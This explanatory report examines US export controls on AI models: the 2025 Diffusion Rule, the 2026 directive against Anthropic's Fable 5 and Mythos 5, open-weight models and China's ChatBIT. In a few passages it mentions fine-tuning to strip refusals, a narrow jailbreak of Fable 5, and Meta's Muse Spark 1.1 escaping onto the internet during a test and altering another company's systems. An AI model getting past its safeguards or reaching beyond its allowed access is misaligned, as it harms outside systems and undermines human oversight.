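# Can export controls on AI models keep advanced systems from rival countries, and do rival countries' models carry different values?

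## How can a rival country get an advanced AI model, and what can an export control act on?

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to transfer an item or technology to a foreign country or person. The United States has long applied such controls to weapons and to civilian products with military uses, and since October 2022 to the chips used to train advanced AI. It has also tried to control AI models themselves, through a January 2025 rule and a June 2026 directive to the developer Anthropic. China is the rival American officials mostly have in mind.

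Supporters of export controls on AI models hold that they can keep advanced systems out of a rival's hands. People on several sides of the debate also hold that models built in rival countries, above all in China, carry different values from American ones. This second claim is less precise, since "values" may refer to political censorship, moral judgements, or how much a developer cares about safety. An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, lists censorship next to bioweapons, cyber capability and "sensitive data flowing to Beijing" among the worries about open models. The two claims are independent, since controls could succeed against a country whose models behaved just like American ones. Both matter when a government chooses a policy, because a third country that cannot get an American model may adopt a Chinese one.

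### What a model consists of

Advanced AI models are very large mathematical functions that take in text, images or computer code and produce more of it. A model's output for a given input depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the calculation affects the next. A large model may have a trillion weights. To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, runs the model on an enormous body of text, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats.

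Training an advanced model takes a great deal of arithmetic. The 2025 rule set its threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a top AI chip of 2022, would need about 3,200 years to do that many. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need a little under four months. The result is a file of weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Models are hard to control mostly because they are so much easier to copy than to make.

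Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Developers fine-tune their models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and someone else with the weights can use fine-tuning to remove the refusals.

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights private and sell hosted access, in which the model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers and customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface (API). A model available only through hosted access is closed. Companies host open-weight models too, so a model offered through an API may still have public weights.

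### Five routes to a capable system

The simplest way for a rival country to get an advanced model is to download published weights. After that single download, it needs nothing more from the developer. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, and that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, the stages of supply that a rival cannot easily go around.

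A rival can instead use a closed model through hosted access, sending questions and receiving answers without obtaining the weights. The developer can keep records, refuse requests or close the account, provided it knows who the customer is.

Distillation starts with the same traffic. The rival sends a model many requests, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. Only text crosses the border, and any single exchange may look like ordinary customer use. The rival still needs chips and a model to train. Experiments are needed to determine how much capability it can gain this way.

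A rival country can steal a model's weights over a network or through an employee who carries them out on a storage device. If the theft succeeds, the country can run and alter the model indefinitely, as it could with a downloaded open-weight model.

Finally, a country can train its own model with chips, chipmaking machines, engineers and published research from abroad. It can also use foreign chips without importing them. A Chinese company, for example, can rent computing power in a third country, send its data there and bring home the finished weights. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set out to restrict this arrangement in November 2026. The 2025 US rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also warned cloud companies that if they helped certain foreign customers train advanced models, there was a substantial risk that the weights,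 "due to their digital nature", would end up somewhere that required a licence.

A developer can combine these routes, for example by starting from a downloaded model, distilling a closed one into it and doing the training on rented chips. The effect of a control that closes one route therefore depends a good deal on how well the others can replace it.

### What the law can reach

The United States controls exports through three systems, according to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025). The Treasury administers sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" products, which have civilian uses as well as military, terrorist or law-enforcement ones. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this licensing under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. BIS is responsible for controls on commercial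 AI models.

An exporter first has to establish whether BIS has jurisdiction over the item. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers nearly everything located in the United States, nearly everything of American origin wherever it is, and foreign goods in which controlled American content exceeds a set share of the value. That share is usually 25 percent, or 10 percent for the most heavily embargoed countries, and for some sensitive items any amount is enough. If BIS does have jurisdiction, whether the exporter needs a licence depends on whether the item has an entry on the Commerce Control List, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS can also inform a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in 2026.

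Exporters are responsible for applying for a licence, so a control works best when someone within reach of American law holds the item and can refuse to send it.

Whether an AI model counts as an item is not obvious. The regulations cover commodities, software and technology. A chip is plainly a commodity. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a Defense Department reference page, gives the definition of technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item, in any form, including blueprints, formulae and "models". *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the word "models" has been in that definition since at least 1996, so it can hardly have referred to today's systems. The definition also requires a separate item for which the information is necessary, and according to Mayer Brown the 2026 directive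 did not identify one.

Sending a controlled item out of the country, physically or electronically, counts as an export. So does a "deemed export", in which a company lets a foreign national in the United States see controlled technology or source code. The law treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Reading a document or having a conversation about the technology is enough. AI developers hire from all over the world, so a control on technology also restricts which of their own staff may work with it.

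Some transfers of data abroad do not count as exports. A company may store unclassified technology or software on a foreign server if it encrypts the data from end to end to a set standard, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not deliberately store it in a listed country, such as China or Russia. If the company gives someone a password that it knows will release controlled technology, it needs the same authorisation as it would for the technology itself.

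Hosted access fits these categories badly because the customer never receives the program. BIS (2009) advised a company that supplying computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the regulations, since the provider shipped nothing to the user. The provider did not have to ask about the customer's nationality, and it was not the exporter of data the customer produced. BIS added that an American provider needs a licence if it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that its service will directly help with chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or with missiles in certain countries. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to programs that run in the cloud. The foreign user sends data in and gets processed data back, so no software is exported, although BIS said that technology might be.

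Both opinions predate today's AI services. By their reasoning, though, a foreign customer who queries a closed model receives no software export, and a distiller collects only the output of a service. The Commerce Department took a different view in its 2026 directive, which treated access to Anthropic's models as requiring a licence. Mayer Brown called this novel and pointed to a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill would seem unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

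The regulations do not cover technology or software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on a public website. They also exempt the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend, and are free, to publish them. BIS still controls some encryption software, as well as files that a computer-controlled machine tool can turn directly into a gun, even after they are posted online. Neither exception mentions the weights of AI models.

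Export controls cover theft in principle. Any act that releases controlled technology or software "to yourself or another person" needs the authorisation that an export would need, so, read literally, the rule requires a hacker to get a licence before copying controlled weights. Nobody expects a foreign intelligence service to comply. A government can more usefully make the holder guard the weights better, for instance by making security a condition of a licence.

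For a rival that trains its own model, the relevant tool is the foreign direct product rule. It lets BIS claim jurisdiction over an item that a foreign company makes abroad if the item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the essential equipment in the plant that makes it is such a product. A factory in Asia that etches chips with machines derived from American technology can therefore need an American licence to sell those chips to China, even if no part of them has ever been in the United States. Each version of the rule specifies which products and which destinations or buyers it covers. The 2025 rule would have extended this approach to model weights. As Perkins Coie read it, a closed model above the threshold would have come under American jurisdiction if someone abroad had trained it on controlled chips. BIS never enforced that rule and rescinded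 it in November 2026.

### Denial, delay and cost

People who argue about whether export controls work are often judging them against different aims. A control may aim to keep a rival from ever getting a capability, to delay the rival, or only to raise the cost, so that the rival pays more for the same result or can afford fewer copies of it.

Writers on both sides describe American policy as denying technology to rivals. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares current controls on China with those of the Cold War, cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that control of technological and financial chokepoints lets Washington coerce its adversaries and deny them key capabilities. The article then questions whether controls on China are as potent as their advocates believe. Another essay in Lawfare describes a policy of withholding the best American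 models from rivals, and calls it a fallacy that denial keeps the United States ahead.

Supporters often make a more modest case. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington research institute that favours controls, wants them to raise China's costs and slow its progress. It wants the United States to use the time gained to expand allied production of components, tighten enforcement, and put American AI into use faster than China can deploy its own. On this view, the delay would be worth much less if the United States did not use it.

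Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports evidence that controls have limited the computing power available to Chinese companies, but observes that they did not stop the Chinese developer DeepSeek from building highly competitive open-weight models. If the goal was to deny China such models, the controls failed. They may have succeeded in making development harder, since DeepSeek had less computing power than it wanted. We can't tell whether they delayed DeepSeek, because nobody observed when it would have released the same models with all the chips it wanted. Suppose a rival takes nine months to match an American model. That gap alone doesn't show whether the rival would have taken three months without the control, which would mean a six-month delay, or nine months anyway, which would mean no delay.

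A commentary in Just Security, another publication on law and security, argues that controls are unlikely to succeed because they can no longer determine who leads in AI, though it accepts that they "may buy time and complicate an adversary's path to the frontier." FDD would count that delay as the purpose of the policy, so the two may not disagree much about what controls do.

Even a control's effect on a rival's costs can be misleading if measured too early. Chatham House argues that developers short of chips have responded by making their algorithms and model designs more efficient. A company that learns to work with fewer chips under a control keeps that skill afterwards, so a policy that raises a rival's costs in the first year could lower them by the fifth.

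## What happened when the United States put export controls on AI models?

The United States tried twice to control AI models, first by restricting copies of them and then by restricting their use. The January 2025 rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but BIS never enforced it. The June 2026 directive ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two named models, and the Commerce Department withdrew it 18 days later.

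### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, covering the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that advanced models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, support offensive cyber operations and aid mass surveillance. It wanted to keep such models from malicious actors while letting trusted foreign companies have them.

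The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used training compute as a proxy for a model's capability. The count included both original training and later fine-tuning, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). BIS believed that no existing model reached the threshold of 10^26 operations, but expected the most advanced ones to reach it soon. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold was roughly double the compute used to train the largest models of the time.

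An exporter needed a licence to send 4E091 weights to any country. How BIS would treat the application depended on where the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters. The rule listed 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. An exception let companies based there or in the United States receive weights without a licence. They had to store the weights in a facility that met the rule's security standards and keep them out of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia.

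For everyone else, BIS would start from a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless the applicant gave it a strong reason not to. This would apply equally to Polish and Chinese companies, according to the rule's text as AGORA reproduces it. The rule was more lenient on chips, with a presumption of approval for the partners and, up to a national quota, for countries in between such as Poland. A quota limits how many chips a country can gather, but a country needs only one copy of a model's weights, which may be why BIS had no middle category for weights.

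The security standards required a facility to keep the weights on dedicated devices, vet people who could enter the data centre unescorted, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection that led to the weights. If a connection was fast enough to carry the weights out within six months, the facility could offer access only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a terabyte of weights, that speed is about 63 kilobytes a second, much slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

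The rule did not restrict hosted access to models. Its conditions for approved data centres abroad stated that API access was "not prohibited", and that this would change only if BIS placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. Permanent regular employees of American and partner-country companies could also work with the weights, whatever their nationality.

Published weights were outside the rule altogether. BIS had judged that the benefits of letting developers publish them outweighed the risks for the time being. A company could also take a published model, train it further and keep the result closed. By Perkins Coie's account, the new model came under control only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. (WilmerHale gives lower figures, 10^25 and 10 percent.)

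Finally, BIS exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, even if their training had used more than 10^26 operations. Withholding one model's weights from a rival achieves little when the rival can download a better model. The effective threshold would rise as open models improved. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that developers could classify their own models, using BIS guidance or technical opinions from two government bodies, or ask BIS to classify them.

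### Sorting three models

Three invented models show how these provisions fit together. Suppose Birch ranks first on the usual tests, Aspen second and Cedar third, and Cedar is the best open-weight model anywhere.

| Model | Weights | Training operations | Licence under 4E091? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen | Closed | 3 × 10^26 | Yes, worldwide |
| Birch | Closed | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Cedar | Open | 4 × 10^26 | No |

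Aspen is closed, above the threshold and better than anything a rival can download, so the rule applies to it. Its developer could send the weights to a German company with a secure data centre without applying for a licence, but sending them to a Polish company would require one, which the government would probably refuse.

Birch is the most capable of the three, but its developer found a more efficient way to train it and used fewer than 10^26 operations. Entry 4E091, the control that BIS wrote for advanced models, therefore does not cover it. Other export rules might still stop a sale to, say, a foreign military.

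Cedar took the most computing power, and anyone in Beijing can download it.

Now suppose that Cedar's developer publishes an improved version that beats Aspen. By BIS's summary of the rule, Aspen should no longer be controlled, because it is weaker than the best open model. The legal text is less clear, because it compares training operations, not test scores. It exempts a closed model trained with fewer operations than someone would need to train a model equal to the best open one, and Perkins Coie takes this to mean the minimum number needed. Birch's developer has shown that 6 × 10^25 is enough. Aspen used five times that, so on a literal reading it stays under control even though everyone can download something better. BIS might well have read the provision more generously. The difficulty arises because the rule measures capability by operations while developers are learning to get more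 capability out of each operation.

### The trouble with a compute threshold

BIS expected the most advanced models to pass 10^26 operations soon. That would happen if developers improved their models mainly by using more operations to train them. If the improvement came more from better algorithms, a model like Birch could match the most advanced models while staying below the threshold, and the rule would not cover it.

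BIS could have lowered the threshold, and its announcement described 10^26 operations as the level at which the controls would "initially" apply. But it would have had to keep lowering it as algorithms improved. If better algorithms halved the operations needed for a given capability each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take only 2.5 × 10^25 in January 2027. A threshold low enough to cover the newer model would also cover many less efficient models that nobody has reason to worry about.

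Enforcement would have been difficult too. Outsiders can only estimate how many operations were used to train a closed model, so a regulator has to rely on the developer's own count or inspect its records. American developers might have cooperated, but the rule also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips, and those companies would have had less reason to.

Computing power still matters, because developers also need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A government might therefore slow a rival by limiting its supply of chips, even if the number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to what the model can do.

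The Trump administration dropped the rule for other reasons. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS still aimed to keep American technology from adversaries. Because it dropped the rule before applying it to any model, the rule's end is poor evidence that controls on weights cannot work.

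The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that Commerce's announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. BIS reversed the Diffusion Rule through an interim rule on chips that took effect on 19 November 2026, as Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) records.

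### The June 2026 directive

Entry 4E091 was still formally in force, though unenforced, when the Commerce Department turned its attention to Anthropic. The department did not use the entry because its concern was who could use Anthropic's models, and the company did not share the models' weights.

The directive named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards against misuse, including cyberattacks. It lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5, which it gave to a smaller group. Early in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most advanced models before release.

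Anthropic says it received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreign employees at its own US offices. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. According to Mayer Brown, the company said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice.

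On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that it could now provide the model to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the public version, remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request.

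On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026) reports the terms in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, citing a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

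Fable 5 began to return worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 did not. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had clearance to release Mythos 5 to American organisations and planned to "coordinate with the government" before widening access to other partners at home and abroad. Anthropic therefore kept consulting the government about foreign access after the law no longer required it.

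The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. Mayer Brown doubts the directive's legal basis but accepts that what the public already knew about the models' offensive abilities gave some support to the worry about foreign intelligence services.

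Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a method of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. As the company understood it, this jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

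Anthropic distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although the company expected that someone eventually would. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

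The two sides may not have disagreed much about the facts. A narrow jailbreak can do little harm and still worry an intelligence official, because it shows that the safeguards can fail and the next method might bypass more of them. Anthropic itself doubted that any developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The export regulations were not written to determine how much of that risk justifies taking a model away from everyone.

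### Sorting users by nationality

The shutdown showed that an American developer can close a hosted model worldwide within hours, but closing it only to foreigners was much harder.

A developer usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, but none of these reveals citizenship, so it cannot easily tell a French engineer in Chicago from an American one. Checking the citizenship of people who use the model through a business customer is even harder, because the developer may see only which company sent the request. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that companies had built the models into internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous software agents. A foreign employee could use such a tool without knowing which model it called. To cut off only the users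 covered by the controls, Anthropic would have needed proof of nationality from its own users, and its business customers would have had to collect it from theirs.

That might be possible with enough time. Banks routinely check their customers' identities, and a government could require developers to do the same for their most capable models. A control based on where a company is headquartered, as in the Diffusion Rule, would also be easier to apply than one based on each user's nationality. Anthropic had difficulty with an order that covered every foreigner and took effect at once. A narrower control with six months' notice might have gone quite differently.

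The ban on foreign staff also caused problems. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that it cut off most engineers at American AI companies from their own flagship models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. That figure probably overstates how many were affected, since many foreign-born engineers have become American citizens. But even a much smaller share would include people Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards that worried the government. Lutnick's second letter restored their access, but only to Mythos 5.

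We can't learn much from the episode about whether such a control would hold back China. Eighteen days is short compared with the months developers take to train and release a model. Anyone who had collected answers from Fable 5 before 12 June still had them afterwards, and other capable American models stayed online throughout. The government was also reacting to an American company's report of a flaw in a safeguard. The terms on which it relented concerned security at Anthropic and didn't limit which countries could use Fable 5.

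Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the directive and advertised it as available without regard to borders. Z.ai must have trained the model before the directive, so the directive may have affected the release date, the marketing, and perhaps how many foreign customers were willing to consider the model, but not what the model could do.

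### Is access an export?

Even if a developer can sort its users, the Commerce Department may lack the power to make it do so. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter of 12 June. One, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a provision of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

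The second ground doesn't fit well with what the department did. The provision is about certain countries, but the letter required a licence even for Canadian or Japanese users, which Mayer Brown calls "without precedent". The provision also applies only to items that the regulations already cover, so Commerce had to assume that a model is such an item and that letting someone send it questions counts as exporting it.

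BIS had long taken the opposite view of access in its cloud opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies across the industry relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic. The 2025 Diffusion Rule took the same view as the opinions, controlling weights but not API access.

The government's position has some merit. The 2009 opinion imagined a provider whose computers processed the customer's own data, but a model can supply knowledge the customer never had, such as working code to break into a particular system. If that output counts as controlled technology, sending it abroad could be an export even under the old opinions. Mayer Brown offers a similar, narrower reading of the directive, in which BIS was worried about the models' offensive output and made no claim over AI models in general. This argument would justify requiring licences for dangerous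 answers, but it is harder to see how it would justify requiring them for harmless requests, such as a foreigner asking for help with a cover letter.

BIS also has some authority over what Americans do at home and abroad, separate from its authority over items. That might have been a more natural basis for telling a company whom it may serve, but neither of the grounds Mayer Brown lists relies on it.

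Congress could settle the question of access by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which was still pending at the end of June 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if the Act becomes law, someone could argue that an AI model is not an "item".

BIS acted on chips without waiting for the bill. Its interim rule of November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because chips have to be shipped, BIS can attach conditions to how the buyer uses them. This approach does little to control a model that runs on American chips in an American data centre.

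A federal court might also have decided whether Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made that argument among others when it sued the government to have the directive struck down. Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, while the suit was under way. A judge could easily dismiss such a case without ruling on the law, because there is no order left to strike down. Legion LegalTech could reply that the dispute is not over because Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions.

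Mayer Brown suggested that BIS publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that developers would know in advance whether theirs qualified. The White House instead completed its voluntary review scheme in August 2026 and does not plan to publish it. The scheme leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The Diffusion Rule also left them out.

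## Can a model whose weights are published be kept from a rival?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can reliably keep the model from a rival, because digital copies are exact and cost almost nothing to make. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which a gigabit internet connection can download in a little over six hours. A government can still influence which models developers publish and whether a rival has enough computers to run many copies.

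### Why nobody can recall published weights

Developers usually publish weights on Hugging Face, an American website that hosted more than two million public models by 2025 (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The American government could order the site to take a model down, but anyone who had already downloaded it would keep a working copy and could post it on a server in another country.

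Some developers release model weights without relying on a website. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to President Biden from a Commerce Department agency, gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server for a government to shut down.

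In June 2026 Anthropic could switch off two closed models within hours, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded. If the developer finds a dangerous ability a week after release, it can publish a corrected version, though people who want that ability will keep the old one.

Many developers publish model weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that these terms are often hard to enforce. The developer has to learn of the breach, but a model running on someone else's computers need not send any data back. The developer then needs a court with jurisdiction over the user, which is hard to find if the user is a foreign army.

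The 2025 Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, but WilmerHale cautioned that the exemption depended on a model's licence, since export law counts something as published only if people may freely pass it on. A developer that forbade downloaders to share the weights might therefore have brought its model under export control without stopping anyone from downloading it.

### What a rival needs to run them

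To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory. Many data-centre chips have 80 gigabytes of it, so Kimi K3 would need at least 35 of them at one byte per weight, plus some memory for the calculation itself. Operators can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation), though this usually reduces quality somewhat. At half a byte per weight, 18 chips could hold the model. A government could easily afford that many, though they would be a major expense for a small company.

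Many open models are far smaller. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some run on a personal device. Gomes describes free programs that run quantised models on consumer hardware.

Controls on chips therefore do little to stop a rival from running one copy of a published model, but they may limit how many copies it can run. A thousand copies of Kimi K3, working around the clock as software agents, would take about 35,000 of those chips. A rival that downloads a model also doesn't have to train one. NTIA worried that open weights could undercut American chip controls because a country short of chips could use the ones it had to run models instead of training them.

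### How Chinese military researchers used Llama

The best-known military use of an American open model is a Chinese program called ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang (2024), reporting for Reuters, described a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three Chinese institutions. Two belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers built ChatBIT from Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion weights that Meta had published. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and give commanders reliable information for operational decisions, according to The Japan Times (2024), which carried the Reuters report.

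The team adapted the model by training it on 100,000 records of military conversations, The Decoder reports. That is a tiny amount of text compared with what Meta had used to train Llama. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it.

ChatBIT performed about 90 percent as well as GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model*. The percentage means little unless we know which test produced it. If the questions resembled the 100,000 training records, a small model could score well on them and still be much weaker than GPT-4 at everything else. Llama 2 was also out of date by the time the news broke. NTIA observed in July 2024 that Meta's newer Llama 3 8B beat a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights on several tests.

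The ChatBIT paper is evidence of an experiment, but does not establish that any Chinese unit relies on the tool. Still, the public record probably understates military use of open models. Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because its makers wrote about it. If a military downloaded an American model and kept quiet, Meta and everyone else would have little to notice. Secrecy is one attraction of open models, since a military can run them on a closed network and never send its questions to an American company. NTIA thought such models could help with tasks from target recognition to coordinating drone swarms, but said nobody knew how much they added to what rival militaries could do without them.

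Keeping Llama 2 unpublished might have delayed the researchers by some months, or only made them choose a different model. At one byte per weight, the version they used fits on a good gaming graphics card, and other developers were publishing models of similar size. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues more generally that publishing a model adds little risk if a rival already has something comparable. An open model would be more worrying if it could do something dangerous that no other available model could.

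### The comparison with encryption

Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Opponents of controls on open models often cite the American attempt to restrict encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them.

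In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export only weakened versions, typically with 40-bit keys. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. American customers could buy products with 128-bit keys, which are too numerous for anyone to try them all.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters also printed PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, in books, which anyone could legally export. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and turned them back into working software.

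The Clinton administration loosened export controls on encryption in 1996. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, it was clear by then that the controls had made innocent internet users abroad less secure and hurt American companies, with little evidence that they were achieving their aims. In 2000 the government removed most of the remaining limits on publicly available encryption code.

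Published weights would be at least as hard to contain as PGP. Unpublished weights should be easier to control than encryption was, because an encryption method fits in a few pages. A mathematician in another country could read it, or invent a different one, and write a program. Nobody can rebuild a model's weights from a description; they would have to train their own model, which takes chips, data and months of work. The weights also couldn't be exported as a book, because a trillion weights printed 1,500 to a page would fill about 670 million pages.

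Unlike PGP, the largest AI models also need data-centre chips, which a government can try to restrict. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, so controls on computers could not practically have limited its use.

AI models also become outdated much faster than encryption methods. A good encryption method from the 1990s can still protect a message today, but Llama 2 had fallen well behind newer models within a year. A government that fails to control one model may therefore still gain something by controlling its successor, provided the successor is much better and nobody else publishes an equal. Governments had less to gain from a second attempt at controlling encryption, because the first generation of strong software was already good enough.

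### Licensing a model before publication

A government that wants any control over open weights therefore has to act before a developer publishes them. NTIA reached this conclusion in 2024, reasoning that once a capability appears in one open model, removing it from the rest may be impossible. The agency listed possible restrictions, including requiring a licence before release, allowing only hosted access, and releasing a model in stages, with access widening as evidence of safety accumulates.

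Khawam thinks export controls need a chokepoint. Before a model's weights are published, the developer is the obvious candidate, because it is subject to American law and, unless the weights have been stolen, holds every copy.

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the government should review open models as it does closed ones and ban those that fail. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. When Meta disclosed this in August 2026, it was planning to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing a model's weights should exempt it from testing.

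MacCarthy argues that even if weights can spread around the world in minutes, users still need somewhere to get them and somewhere to run them. A ban could reach Hugging Face and American cloud companies, and most businesses would avoid a model they had to find on the black market. This is persuasive about ordinary businesses, but a rival's military has its own data centres and needs only one copy from anywhere. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach offshore users and proposes cooperating with China on narrow shared dangers, such as biological weapons.

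A licence that prevents publication avoids this problem, but only for models that American developers make. Cremean notes that the Export Control Reform Act requires the government to consider three things before it controls an emerging technology: its development in foreign countries, the effect of controls on American development, and how well the controls would limit its spread. The first weighs against controlling open-weight models. Most of the capable ones are now Chinese, according to Hedlin, and the US government cannot withhold from China what Chinese companies have already published. A licensing rule could deny China something only if an American developer wanted to publish a model clearly better than the Chinese ones.

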